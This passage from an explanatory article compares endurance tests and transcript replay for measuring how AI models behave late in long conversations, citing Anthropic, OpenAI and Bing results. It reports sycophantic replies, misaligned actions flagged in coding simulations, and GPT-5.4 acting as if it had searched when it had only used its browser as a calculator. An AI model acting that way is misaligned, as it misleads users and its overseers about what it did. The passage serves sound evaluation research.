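| Replace the earlier turns with neutral text of the same length | Few failures, since neutral text is not a load | Behaviour still differs from turn 1 if length is the cause, but not if content is |
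| Put the same turns in a different order | About the same failure rate, under Miner's rule | The failure rate may change a lot |
| Replace the model's own errors with correct replies | No recovery | Fewer failures, if the errors were part of the cause |

For a stateless model, the results of the first two tests follow from the definition of stateless. In a real product, the tests can still reveal that the service saves text between chats or that a replay left out part of the context.

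The neutral-text test needs to be run at several lengths. In the padding experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues, the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals partly reversed between 200,000 and 800,000 random tokens, while its ability to do the tasks kept falling. A tester who tried only one length would have missed this. The experiments also produced a small share of refusals that came after the agent had started work. A tester who reads only the final answer would count these as safe, even if the agent had already done something harmful.

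Reordering the turns is a useful test only when each turn makes sense by itself, as in a list of unrelated questions. In most conversations, moving a turn would leave the assistant answering a question nobody had asked yet, and any change in behaviour might come from that confusion. Only a large effect of order would count against the fatigue framing, since the order of loads matters a little in metal too.

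For the last test, the corrected replies should be about as long as the errors they replace, so that the edit doesn't change the length of the context as well as its content. A clear recovery would be hard to reconcile with wear, but a failure to recover would not prove damage, because the user's pressure would still be in the context.

For these comparisons, 900 independent samples in each condition are enough to detect a rise in failures from 10 to 15 per cent, which would be about three times its standard error. Using the same transcripts in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because each transcript's difficulty then affects both conditions equally.

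### How developers tested long interactions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published results from both kinds of test for conversations about suicide and self-harm. One used multi-turn scenarios of varying urgency. The other used a form of replay that Anthropic calls prefilling, in which the tested model continues real conversations that users shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies, some of which were inappropriate. The table shows the percentage of appropriate responses, and its first column covers single messages that involved clear risk.

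| Model | Single message | Multi-turn scenario | Replayed conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The models score almost the same on single messages, but both kinds of longer test separate them clearly and in the same order. Scores can't be compared between columns because the conversations differ. As Anthropic points out, the replay test measures whether a newer model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how likely the newer model is to respond well throughout a conversation of its own.

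The two methods gave such different results for sycophancy that running only one would mislead a developer. In one test, a second model acted out worrying scenarios over dozens of exchanges, and all three models in the 4.5 family scored 70 to 85 per cent lower (better) than Opus 4.1. In the other, the models continued old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 37 per cent. Anthropic attributes Haiku's lead to training that emphasised pushing back, sometimes more than users like. Anthropic drew these conversations from a broad set without filtering for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

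*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest use of replay so far. The OpenAI team took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model then checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

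The predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of them had hardly changed.

The researchers also tested the effect of using another model's transcripts by having GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2. Using the older model's conversations changed the estimated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real service. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay estimate for this behavior was 1.7 per 100,000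 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

These results are encouraging for replay, but they come from ordinary traffic and closely related models. Two models have many more chances to diverge by the late turns of a conversation under pressure, so another model's transcripts could be less suitable for testing those turns.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both replay and adaptive attacks. In one test, automated attackers talk to the model over several turns and change their approach after each answer. OpenAI reports the results by attack budget, where a model given a budget of *n* attacks passes only if it resists all *n*. The pass rate would fall as the budget grows even if the chance of giving in to each attack stayed constant, so the fall is not evidence of wear. In a separate simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many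 flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's recent system cards continue to include multi-turn tests. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation. Replaying a single late reply could not reveal this. A month later, Anthropic added a multi-turn test on election integrity for Claude Opus 5, and the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

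### Microsoft's turn limit on Bing chat

The best-known turn limit dates from February 2023, when Microsoft was previewing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reported that the company had found sessions of 15 or more questions could make the bot repetitive or let users provoke it into unhelpful replies. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day.

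Microsoft justified the five-turn limit by saying that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit also looks like an engineer's safety factor, because it is a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, but Microsoft did not justify it that way. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it cleared the context at the end of each session. This reset would be useless against wear. Confusion from long sessions is a weaker explanation for the daily cap, because a user's fiftieth turn of the day could come in a fresh session. Microsoft gave no separate reason for the cap in its post.

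Microsoft soon raised the limit, which was already six turns when the company added a counter to the chat window. By mid-March it was 20 turns per session and 200 per day, and on 1 June it rose to 30 and 300, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*.

gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes one of the changes that made this possible. In longer chats, the model sometimes could not tell its own answers from search results and users' questions, so Microsoft added tags that marked who had said what. If the tags were responsible for much of the improvement, the company had made long conversations safer by changing the format of the input. But it made other changes in the same weeks, and no published test separates their effects.

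### Finding contexts and measuring them

It makes sense to use endurance tests to find contexts in which a model fails, and replay to measure how often it fails in them. Replay alone can test only contexts that someone has already collected, and a new model may produce contexts that its predecessors never did, especially if it can work for longer or use new tools. An endurance test can reach those new contexts, but it is an inefficient way to measure the failure rate at one late turn.

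The tester has to keep the conversations that went well. Suppose 900 conversations reach turn 100 and 90 of them fail there purely by chance. If the tester replays only those 90, about 9 will fail again, and it will look as if the model has improved. If some contexts are more dangerous than others, the 90 will include too many of them, and their failure rate on replay will overstate the rate for all conversations. Replaying a random sample of all 900 avoids both mistakes.

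Testing a fix would also require repeated runs with and without it, since a single replay without misbehaviour might be luck. After adding new safeguards for its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before. But the company noted that a replayed run might not repeat the original behaviour, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

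Agents are the hardest case for replay, because their actions depend on files, websites and other things outside the transcript. Williams and colleagues used one language model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools and another to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. At first the simulation passed as real in 11.6 per cent of comparisons. When the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the judging model were guessing.

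Replay also makes it less obvious to a model that it is being tested. GPT-5.2, used as a detector, classified at least 98.9 per cent of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. The traditional tests were mostly things like coding problems and exam questions, so a long chat with a simulated user might be harder to recognise as a test.

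A replay that stops after one reply cannot show whether the model would recover at the next turn or whether the user would give up. The tester can let a simulated user continue from the replayed point for another five or ten turns, which takes much less computation than starting from the beginning. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but they were estimating average rates in ordinary traffic, and recovery matters more in the few conversations that have already gone wrong.

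Neither method is good at finding very rare failures by random sampling. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. For rare but severe risks, OpenAI considers traditional tests the better choice because their designers can target a particular danger. An endurance test with a determined simulated user can also target one.

Finally, transcripts go out of date. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public set of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The old transcripts were still useful, which helps outside researchers who can't see a company's traffic. But a developer who relies on replay will need new endurance runs or recent conversations for each generation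 of models.
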